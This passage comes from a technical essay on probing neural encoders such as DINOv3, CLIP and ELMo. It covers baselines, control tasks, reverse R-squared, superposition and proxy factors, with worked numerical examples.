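Untrained scores also differ a lot between architectures. With cross-validated penalties, the small, medium and large versions of DINOv3 score 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74 before training, and 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91 after. Their vectors have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers, so the untrained scores rise with width, as the proposition would suggest, although the models also differ in other ways. ResNet-50, whose vector has 2,048 numbers, scores 0.95 untrained and 0.93 trained, so its high trained score doesn't by itself show that it learned to represent position.

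An average over factors can hide where training helped. Kutluozen and colleagues had earlier built a simpler benchmark in which each picture shows a single cartoon face controlled by 15 numbers. Untrained DINOv3 did as well as the trained version on the face's position, size and skin colour, with R-squared above 0.85. For eye colour and the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, the untrained encoder scored at most 0.23 and mostly near zero, while the trained one scored 0.67 to 0.99. Moving a large face or changing its skin colour alters many pixels, so almost any random feature responds to it, whereas widening the mouth alters very few. The trained encoder's advantage on the small parts grew gradually from layer to layer, which makes it more likely that training produced it.

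### Pixels, colour histograms and word counts

The simplest baseline is a constant prediction: the mean for a count or position, and the more common answer for presence. R-squared and balanced accuracy already account for it. A stronger baseline fits the probe directly to the input. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank their pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a linear probe on the resulting 3,072 numbers. The table compares the R-squared from these pixels with that from DINOv3 on SVG-World and three standard collections of generated pictures.

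| Pictures | Raw pixels | DINOv3, untrained | DINOv3, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites (flat white shapes) | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes (one object in a coloured room) | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D (realistic robot-arm scenes) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On SVG-World, the factors were easier to predict from the pixels than from the trained encoder's output. Each person and animal in that benchmark moves within its own fixed area, so a linear model can probably find a position by giving larger weights to pixels further to the right. The trained encoder made the factors easier to predict only on MPI3D. On the other three benchmarks, it would be misleading to say that the encoder "extracted" the factors, since they were at least as easy to predict from the pixels. Beating an untrained network is therefore a weaker result than it may seem,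 because the factors can be harder to predict from an untrained network's output than from the pixels.

One baseline for colour is a histogram, which gives the share of the picture's pixels that have each colour. In the invented scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, "contains red" is true whenever the red share is above zero, so a probe on the histogram would be nearly perfect. The histogram is also a useful baseline for relations because it has no information about where anything is. If an encoder's score for "red left of blue" is no better than the histogram's, the encoder may have retained only how much red and blue there is.

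Word counts are a similar baseline for captions. The caption "a red cube, a blue sphere, a red cylinder" contains "red" twice, "blue" once, each shape word once and "a" three times. The counts of the colour and shape words are the targets for colour and shape, and the count of "a" is the number of objects, so a linear probe on word counts would score perfectly on all of these without an encoder. Perfect scores on a text encoder's output therefore show only that it preserves these counts. Testing whether it encodes more than that requires captions with the same words but different meanings, such as "a red cube, a blue sphere" and "a blue cube, a red sphere".

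### Control tasks with random labels

A probe with many weights can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were predicting parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags are arbitrary, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

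selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its small gain on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help, but smaller hidden layers and stronger weight penalties did, as did fewer training examples for parts of speech.

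Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the part of speech. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy, close to both trained layers, with a selectivity of 20.6.

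Control tasks need some adaptation for scenes. Words recur, so a probe can reuse tags it memorised in training when it is tested. If every scene is new, memorised labels don't help, so a probe trained on shuffled labels will score about 0.5 on test scenes, and subtracting 0.5 from the real score adds no information. The control becomes informative when scenes repeat. With the 192 combinations of two coloured shapes mentioned earlier, an experimenter could assign each combination a random yes or no and split the pictures at random. A linear probe with 768 weights might well memorise all 192 answers, in which case a high score for a real factor under the same split could also come from memorising.

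Shuffling labels within groups can also help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on a language model's internal states, taken from different positions in its written reasoning, to predict whether transplanting a state succeeds. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, so the control probe can use position but nothing else. The real probes beat it by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for another.

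The same control works for "contains red" in the invented scenes, where scenes with more objects are more likely to contain red. If the experimenter shuffles the labels among scenes with the same number of objects, a control probe that detects the number perfectly reaches an AUC of 0.70. A real probe with an AUC of 0.75 would be well above chance (0.50), but its selectivity would be only 0.05.

For counts and positions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio in place of a difference:

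probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

It averages the control over ten random permutations. If the errors are squared and the control probe predicts roughly the mean, this is close to R-squared.

Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, since the mostly untrained network above was fairly selective, and a probe that relies on a correlated factor can be too. Pimentel and colleagues object to maximising selectivity. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memory when knowing a language depends so much on it.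 I think they are right about choosing a probe, but their objection is weaker against using the control task to interpret a score, because a researcher still needs to know whether the probe could have succeeded by lookup.

### Information and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare a representation with a deliberately impoverished version of itself. They call the function c that removes the detail a control function, and they measure the gain

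G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the property and R the representation. In their experiments, c replaced each of BERT's vectors with one that depends only on the word and ignores its sentence. When they used standard word vectors called fastText for this, BERT came out ahead on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words it was ahead in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

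In the other six languages the measured gain was slightly negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain can't be below zero, because c(R) contains no more information about T than R does, by the data-processing inequality from the first section. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little training data to recover each word's identity from BERT's vectors. Even with the strongest probes they could train, the experiment partly measured how easily a probe could extract the property.

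The argument in the first section, that an encoder's output can never contain more information about a scene than the picture does, is correct. But a researcher who fits a linear probe is usually asking about usable information, which Xu and colleagues define as the information that a limited predictor can extract.

Which information is usable depends on the step that will use it, so treating a linear probe as a stand-in for that step needs justification. The justification is good when the step is itself linear, as when CLIP scores a caption against a picture by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding the results. It is weaker when the vector goes into a large language model, which can do a lot of nonlinear processing. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is arranged so that later steps can use it easily, and they recommend that researchers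 define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

Subtracting a baseline's score has a flaw of its own, which *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses. Suppose two figures move independently, with positions equally spread, and the target is the midpoint between them. A baseline that reveals only the first figure's position gets an R-squared of 0.50, and so does a representation that reveals only the second figure's. Subtraction gives zero, as if the representation had contributed nothing, although the two together predict the midpoint perfectly. Conditional probing fits one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline joined with the representation, and takes the difference:

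I_V(representation → Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline, representation).

In R-squared terms, that is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If the representation had contained the first figure again, the difference would be zero. For scenes, the baseline could be a caption's word counts or a picture's colour histogram.

### When the factor is there but not linear

A linear probe can fail completely on a vector that determines the factor exactly. For example, say each scene has two objects, and each is red or blue with equal probability. The representation has two numbers, one for the left object and one for the right, with 1 for red and −1 for blue. The factor is whether the objects have the same colour.

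| Left, right | h₁ | h₂ | Same colour? | h₁ × h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red, red | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| blue, blue | −1 | −1 | yes | 1 |
| red, blue | 1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| blue, red | −1 | 1 | no | −1 |

For any weights, the outputs w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b for the two "yes" scenes add up to 2b, and so do the outputs for the two "no" scenes. The probe therefore can't put both "yes" scenes above a threshold and both "no" scenes below it. Ridge and logistic regression both set the weights to zero, which gives an R-squared of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. A probe that can multiply h₁ and h₂ gets every scene right. Probing the colour of each object separately would also get every scene right, which is a reason to check simpler factors before concluding that an encoder has lost a complicated one.

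The usual test is to fit a small neural network to the same vectors. If it scores well where the linear probe fails, the vectors contain the factor or something correlated with it. But a nonlinear probe may itself compute the factor. The nonlinear classifier on raw engineering sketches in the first section scored about 0.70, roughly the same as linear probes on the language models. The experimenter should therefore also run the nonlinear probe on the raw input and the untrained encoder.

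She should also check that the probe isn't memorising. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. With default settings, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a simpler probe, which only multiplies pairs of word vectors through a weight matrix, scored 89.0%. After they tuned both for selectivity, the simpler probe was slightly ahead, at 91.0% against 90.5%. A probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, so they concluded that the simpler probe couldn't extract some information about sentence structure.

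Probing earlier layers gives another comparison. If a linear probe finds a factor halfway through an encoder but not at the end, the later layers either discarded it or stored it in another form, and a nonlinear probe at the end can help tell which. If the linear probe fails at every layer, the encoder may never have made the factor linearly decodable, or the image may be too small to show it. The comparison also depends on which vectors are probed. Together, the vectors at a later layer can't contain more information about the image than those at an earlier one, but a single class token can gain information from layer to layer because it draws on the patches. It can also lack a factor that the patches still contain.

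### When there is too little data

A probe may score low because it had too few training scenes. In an unpenalised linear regression with d features and n training scenes, noise in the fitted weights multiplies the best achievable squared error by roughly n/(n − d). If a perfectly fitted probe on 768 features would reach an R-squared of 0.80, the expected score is about 0.78 with 10,000 training scenes but about 0.14 with 1,000. A well-chosen ridge penalty would recover some of the loss, but usually not all.

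The BERT experiments may show the same effect. Pimentel and colleagues' probes left 0.76 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech in Marathi, with about 3,000 training words, and 0.10 bits in Czech, with 1.2 million. The languages differ in other ways too, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. An experimenter who generates her own scenes can check whether the probe needs more data by doubling the training set a few times. If the score is still rising at the largest size, she can't yet conclude that the factor is missing.

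### When factors share directions

A network can store more factors than its vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found it in small networks with a ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Purely linear versions of the same networks never gained from storing more features than they had dimensions.

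An example with three lamps shows what this does to a probe. A scene has a red, a blue and a green lamp, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and at most two are on. The encoder outputs only two numbers, so it gives the lamps directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for blue and (−0.5, −0.87) for green. It multiplies each direction by the lamp's brightness and adds the results. The factor being probed is whether the red lamp's brightness is above 0.5.

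| Lamps | Representation | Red above 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red 0.6, blue 0.9 | (0.15, 0.78) | yes |
| Red 0.6, green 0.9 | (0.15, −0.78) | yes |
| Red 0.9 | (0.90, 0) | yes |
| Red 0.4 | (0.40, 0) | no |

No linear probe can get all four right. If its output is above the threshold for the first two scenes, it is also above the threshold at their midpoint, (0.15, 0). Its output must also be above the threshold at (0.90, 0), so it is above the threshold everywhere between those two points, including at (0.40, 0), where the answer should be no. Someone who knows the three directions, and knows that at most two lamps are on, can still work out every brightness exactly. For example, the first vector lies between the red and blue directions, so those two lamps must be on, and two equations give their brightnesses, 0.6 and 0.9.

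*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factors that are linearly represented from factors that are linearly accessible. If k of N possible concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs a vector with on the order of k log(N/k) numbers to recover them, while a linear method needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k). For 100 active concepts out of a million, the paper's estimates are about 920 numbers for the nonlinear method and 20,000 for the linear one. A typical transformer's vectors have about 4,096 numbers, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. These estimates leave out the constants in the formulas, so they are rough.

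Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated mixing between 50 and 10,000 known factors into shorter vectors, then tested how accurately different methods could tell from a vector whether one particular factor exceeded 0.5. They tested on combinations of factors that they had kept out of the training data. With up to 500 factors, a linear probe was 83% accurate. A method that first learned the factors' directions from the data, then searched for a small set of factors to explain each vector, was 92% accurate. With many more factors, this method learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the linear probe. When given the true directions, the same kind of search stayed near 97% for every number of factors.

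Superposition only partly explains the linear probe's errors in this test. Because some combinations never occurred in training, the probe could also have relied on factors that usually accompanied the target and failed when they didn't.

The difference nearly disappears on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified texts from the internal vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and averaged 95.79% with the search method and 95.62% with a linear probe. The test texts resembled the training texts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. The result therefore doesn't rule out the failure they simulated, but it gives little reason to blame superposition for a low score on ordinary test data.

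Generated scenes may be easier because they contain so few things. By the same rough formula, a linear probe would need a representation of about 500 numbers if ten concepts out of a million were active, and about 1,400 if twenty were. DINOv3's 768 numbers would be enough for ten concepts but not for twenty, and nobody knows how many a picture of five coloured shapes activates.

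## How much of the representation a factor occupies

A linear probe can predict a factor almost perfectly from a very small part of the representation, because it can give a small number a large weight. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for a picture of a ball. The first follows the ball's position, left (−1) or right (1), with a small error. The second follows the brightness of the background. Four kinds of picture are equally common:

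| Ball | Background | Position z | h₁ | h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | dark | −1 | −1.1 | −10 |
| left | bright | −1 | −0.9 | 10 |
| right | bright | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| right | dark | 1 | 1.1 | −10 |

The best probe for position uses only h₁ and reaches an R-squared of 0.99. But h₁ has a variance of 1.01 and h₂ a variance of 100, so nearly all the variation between vectors comes from the background. Searching for similar pictures by comparing the vectors would return pictures with the same background, wherever the ball was.

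### Reversing the regression

Reverse R-squared measures the share of the representation's variance that the factors explain. The experimenter predicts the whole vector from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Az − μ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here z is the list of factors, h̄ is the average representation, E is an average over scenes, and A and μ are the matrix and constant vector that minimize the error. In the example, the best prediction from position is (z, 0). Its average squared error is 100.01 out of a total variance of 101.01, so reverse R-squared is 0.01.

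The general value follows from splitting the representation into a linear image of the factors and a remainder ε that is uncorrelated with them:

h = Az + μ + ε.

Take each factor's mean as zero. If the experimenter predicts h with some other matrix B, the error is (A − B)z + ε. Its two parts are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add up, and the sum is smallest when B = A. Only ε is then left as error. The total variance splits in the same way, which gives

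R²_rev = V(Az) / (V(Az) + V(ε)),

where V is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in a vector. Forward R-squared, the ordinary score of a probe, can be 1 however large V(ε) is, provided that the factors can be read from directions without any remainder. For example, if 12 factors each have their own place in a vector of 768 numbers, and all 768 numbers vary equally and independently, forward R-squared is 1 and reverse R-squared is 12/768, or 0.016.

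This regression has several names. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) calls the result the representation variance explained by a feature, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calls it the strength of a code. Kutluozen and colleagues use "reverse predictivity", a term from neuroscience. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), for instance, predicts neurons' responses from an artificial network's units, then the units from the neurons.

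A factor can also have a high forward score and a tiny share in real models. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) studied wav2vec2, a speech model, after fine-tuning it to identify speakers. In the top layers, a probe could still identify speech sounds with accuracy well above the baseline. The researchers predicted the model's vectors from acoustic, phonetic and speaker features together, then removed one set at a time. Removing the phonetic features barely increased the unexplained variance, while removing speaker identity left almost everything unexplained. They warn that such comparisons depend on how many numbers describe each feature and how detailed the description is.

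### A ceiling for the share

A reverse R-squared of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing how high it could have been. Twelve factors can move a representation in at most 12 independent linear directions, so they can't explain more variance than its 12 most variable directions contain. These directions are the leading principal components. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along the components, and r is the number of linearly independent factors, then

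R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

The proof has two steps. First, because ε is uncorrelated with Az, the variance of Az in any direction is at most the variance of h in that direction. Second, no set of r perpendicular directions contains more of h's variance than the first r principal components.

Kutluozen and colleagues report the raw score alongside R²_rev/C_r, the raw score divided by its ceiling, which makes it easier to compare encoders that concentrate their variance in a few directions with encoders that don't. They used 40 yes-or-no attributes as factors in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CLIP had a higher raw score than DINOv3's class token (0.192 against 0.170), but both had a ratio of 0.28. The ratio doesn't replace the raw score, since an encoder reaches the ceiling only if its leading components contain only the chosen factors.

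### Leading directions and changes of style

Two further tests ask where the explained variance lies and whether a probe still works when the pictures look different.

Spectral concentration is the reverse R-squared of the r leading principal components after each is rescaled to a variance of 1. It equals the share of a component's variance that the factors explain, averaged over the r components. In the ball example, r is 1 and the leading component is h₂, so the score is 0. Rescaling prevents one large component from dominating the score. If two factors explain all of a first component that holds 90% of the variance and none of the second, reverse R-squared is at least 0.90, but spectral concentration is 0.50. Because rescaling also magnifies the small remaining components, r has to match the number of factors. When a representation is an almost perfect linear image of three factors, the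 score is above 0.95 with three components but below 0.30 with 64.

For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues fit a probe on one of SVG-World's two drawing styles and test it on the other. The styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, share a layout, but AquaWorld's dolphin and turtle are horses in WestWorld. A probe that relied on the turtle's appearance should fail on the horse. They centre each style's features and score the probe by the correlation between predicted and true positions. The difference in scale between the styles does not affect this correlation.

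A representation is called a linear world model of some factors if a linear function of those factors accounts for nearly all of it. Such a representation should score close to 1 on all these tests. A low score rules out a linear world model, but a high score doesn't prove that the representation is one.

### A simulation with a known answer

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on networks whose inputs they controlled completely. Each scene consisted of two numbers between −1 and 1, which fixed random cosine functions turned into 256 inputs. A small network turned these into a longer vector, and a linear readout had to recover the two original numbers. They trained some networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and some without, and left others untrained. These are the scores for vectors of 1,024 numbers:

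| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Forward R-squared can't distinguish the three networks, as the random-features result predicts. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. If a vector contains a factor z only as 0.01z, the readout needs a weight of 100 to recover it. Penalising that weight favours networks in which the factor takes up more of the variance. With weight decay, the two leading components held 99.57% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the untrained network.

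Reverse R-squared separated trained from untrained networks at every width tested, but the other tests separated them less well as the vectors grew longer. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with vectors of four numbers to 0.71 with vectors of 1,024. A version of the transfer test that trained the probe on scenes near the centre of the range and tested it on those further out also showed little difference at large widths. The simulation has limited bearing on real encoders such as DINOv3, which are not trained to report positions, because its network was explicitly trained to report the two factors.

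### Cartoon scenes and photographs

On SVG-World, the 12 factors are the horizontal position and depth of each figure. Each cell below gives the trained encoder's score, then the untrained version's. DeiT is an image classifier, and DINOv2 is DINOv3's predecessor.

| Encoder | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, small | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
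| DINOv3, medium | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

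Training raised the share of the representation's variance explained by the figures' positions in every encoder. In the six transformers, it rose from about 2% to between 17% and 26%. This is a much larger relative change than in the forward scores, but at least 74% of the variance remains unexplained. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models predict positions better, but positions explain a smaller share of those models' variance. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds structure related to the factors without reducing the representation to those factors. This seems reasonable, since a general-purpose encoder has to represent more than the positions of six figures.

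The pixel baseline weakens the comparison somewhat. Its shrunken pictures have a reverse R-squared of 0.17, which is 0.42 of their ceiling, a higher ratio than any transformer in the table. Averaging DINOv3's patches instead of taking the class token raises its ratio to 0.47, slightly above the pixels. Relative to the ceiling, position explains much more of the variance in trained encoders than in untrained ones, but mostly no more than it does in the pixels.

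The transfer results vary more. For DINOv3's averaged patches, with a fixed ridge penalty, the mean correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained version it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap stayed at about 0.41, and Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that training produced directions for position that do not depend on style. It is good evidence that something transfers, but a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an R-squared of only about 0.42 even with ideal rescaling, so much of what the probe learned was specific to one style. The result also doesn't hold for every encoder in the table. CLIP transferred hardly better than its untrained copy, and ResNet-50 transferred worse.

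The type of factor also mattered in the earlier single-face pictures. Probes fitted on a limited range of face sizes and tested on sizes outside it had an R-squared of 0.96 for trained DINOv3 and 0.20 for the untrained version. Probes for skin hue failed outside the training range on both encoders, and probes for skin saturation did better on the untrained one.

On the CelebA photographs, trained encoders reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings and untrained ones reached 0.07 to 0.11. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 for trained encoders and 0.02 to 0.03 for untrained ones. These numbers are close to those for the cartoon scenes, so the pattern isn't limited to drawings.

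### When the untrained encoder scores higher

On three standard datasets of generated images, the comparison often reverses. The last two columns show the trained score minus the untrained score after changing how the factors are encoded as numbers.

| Pictures | Encoder | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained | Difference, one number per factor | Difference, categories added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
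| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.09 | 0.61 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.17 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.11 | 0.67 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.07 | −0.49 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.19 | 0.40 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.42 |

An untrained encoder can have a high reverse R-squared because its output stays close to the pixels, and the factors can explain most of the variance in the pixels themselves. In 3D Shapes, they explain 84% of it.

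These untrained encoders also tend to concentrate their variance in very few directions. The participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

measures this. It is 2 if two components share the variance equally, and d if all d components do. For DINOv3 on dSprites, it is 1.9 before training and 4.4 after. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for the difference only in some cases. On MPI3D it puts trained DINOv3 ahead, at 0.53 of its ceiling against 0.42. On dSprites the two ceilings are nearly equal, and the untrained encoder stays far ahead, at 0.74 against 0.11.

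Reverse R-squared depends on how the factors are encoded, because it measures only the variance that a linear function of the supplied numbers can explain. Suppose an encoder outputs just the sine and cosine of an object's hue, with all hues equally common. A linear function explains all of the variance if the experimenter supplies the hue's sine and cosine, but only 30% if she supplies hue as a single number from 0 to 1. The main results for 3D Shapes use sines and cosines for cyclic factors. Replacing them with single numbers changes DINOv3's difference from −0.56 to +0.08, probably for this reason.

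Four of the six comparisons in the table keep their sign under all three encodings; the exceptions are DINOv3 on 3D Shapes and CLIP on MPI3D. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore say that a comparison is defined only for a particular set of factors and a particular encoding of them, and they warn against reading it as a score of encoder quality.

### Whether the parts add up

A representation can also have a simple structure in the part that contains the factors, however small that part is. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask whether an encoder's vector is approximately a sum with one term per factor:

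h ≈ u(colour) + u(shape) + u(size) + …

In a linear factorisation, the representation of a picture is the overall mean plus one vector for each of its factor values, such as u(red) for a red picture. The estimate of u(red) is the average representation of all red pictures minus the overall mean. The version of dSprites used here has 180,000 pictures, one for each combination of six factors, but the factors have only 49 values in total. If the factorisation were exact, 49 vectors and the overall mean would be enough to reconstruct all 180,000 representations.

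Before the reconstruction is scored, the representation is reduced to the directions that linear probes for the factors use, and its principal components are then rescaled to equal variance (whitening). Trained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored about 0.4 to 0.6 on three datasets, while the randomly initialised baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42. Probes were also trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on unseen ones, and encoders with higher factorisation scores generally had higher accuracy. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that better factorisation caused the better accuracy.

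Uselis and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a connection. They consider two-valued factors and require that probes trained on different permitted subsets of the combinations all classify every combination correctly and assign the same probabilities. If the probes are trained in the standard way, the representation must then be an exact sum of one component per factor, and changes in different factors must move it in directions at right angles to each other. The average absolute cosine between directions for different factors, which is 0 at a right angle, was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. Accurate probes alone do not guarantee a sum, since Uselis and colleagues also construct representations that linear classifiers get entirely right but whose factorisation score is as low as 0.32.

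A moderate score is hard to interpret without the random baseline. In one of the paper's invented examples, a two-number representation contains no information about the second of two factors. It scores 0.991 before whitening, because the first factor dominates the variance, and 0.564 afterwards, because one of its two directions is almost fully explained. A score of 0.5 therefore does not imply that the encoder represents every factor moderately well.

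Three different quantities in this literature are called R-squared, and the ball example shows how far apart they can be:

| Quantity | What is predicted | From what | Ball example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward R² | The factor | The representation | 0.99 |
| Reverse R² | The whole representation | A linear function of the factors | 0.01 |
| Factorisation R² | The part that the probes use, rescaled | A sum of one vector per factor value | 0.99 |

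The factorisation score is high because the experimenter discards the background before calculating it. This also helps explain why the two studies' results on dSprites can look so different. In one, trained DINOv3 had a reverse R-squared of 0.09, far below its untrained copy. In the other, every trained encoder that Uselis and colleagues tested had a higher factorisation score than their untrained CLIP model. The studies also used different versions of the pictures and different sets of factors, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

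### Why a small share need not mean a loss

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained far more of the variance than the hard one did, and a plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. Someone judging by that plot would wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the hard property.

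The order of training explained some of the difference. When the network learned the hard property first, the gap narrowed, though the easy property still dominated. The easy property's share had kept growing long after the network mastered it, especially while performance on the hard one was improving fastest. A factor's share can therefore depend on how hard it was to learn and when the network learned it, even when the network outputs both factors equally accurately.

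Reverse R-squared and spectral concentration also underrate factors that an encoder represents along curves, as in the hue example, or in overlapping directions that are rarely active. An encoder can therefore retain a factor whose reverse R-squared is only 0.01. For these cases, Kutluozen and colleagues suggest other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions and describe each vector with only a few of them.

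## When a probe reads one factor through another

Proxy factors can arise even in generated scenes. In the invented scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, the program picks each object's colour and shape independently, yet "contains red" and "contains a cube" have a correlation of 0.15 across scenes. This is because scenes with more objects are more likely to contain red and more likely to contain a cube. Among scenes with the same number of objects, the correlation is zero.

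The number of objects is therefore a proxy factor for both attributes. The experimenter knows how the program makes its random choices, so she can work out before fitting any probes how high a score each proxy allows.

### Scores from the number of objects alone

Suppose an encoder outputs only n, the number of objects in the scene. Each object is independently red with probability 1/4, so a scene with n objects contains a red object with probability 1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

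| Objects | Probability of red | Best guess | Accuracy of that guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | no | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.438 | no | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.578 | yes | 0.578 |
| 4 | 0.684 | yes | 0.684 |
| 5 | 0.763 | yes | 0.763 |
| Average | 0.542 | | 0.667 |

Always guessing "yes" is right in 54.2% of scenes, and guessing from the number of objects is right in 66.7%. A linear probe can reach 66.7%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, just by putting its threshold between two and three objects, without any information about colour.

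The number of red objects, K, has a much stronger proxy: whether there are any. A scene has three objects on average and a quarter of them are red, so K averages 0.75. Its variance has two parts:

Var(K) = 3 × 3/16 + 2 × 1/16 = 0.6875.

The 3/16 is the variance of a single object's being red or not, and the 2 is the variance of n. Now suppose the encoder retains only whether red is present. The best prediction is 0 for scenes without red and 0.75/0.542 = 1.383 for scenes with it, which gives

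R² = (0.542 × 0.458 × 1.383²) / 0.6875 = 0.69.

The number of objects alone gives an R-squared of 0.18, and the two proxies together give at most 0.73. So an R-squared of 0.70 for the number of red objects is poor evidence that an encoder counts them.

### Floors for relation counts

A probe can predict relation counts from the number of objects even more easily, because the two grow together. Suppose the program scatters the objects over the picture instead of lining them up. One to five objects make 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 pairs, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 13.2. The best straight line through these values rises by 2.5 pairs per object. The object count has a variance of 2, so the line explains a variance of 2.5² × 2 = 12.5, and R-squared is 12.5/13.2 = 0.95.

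A pair is horizontal if its two objects lie more beside each other than above each other, and vertical otherwise. As a simplification, treat each pair as horizontal with probability one half, independently of the others. The number of horizontal pairs then has a variance of 13.2/4 = 3.3 from differences in the number of pairs, plus an average of 4/4 = 1 from the coin flips. The best line now rises by 1.25 per object and explains 1.25² × 2 = 3.125, so

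R² = 3.125 / 4.3 = 0.73.

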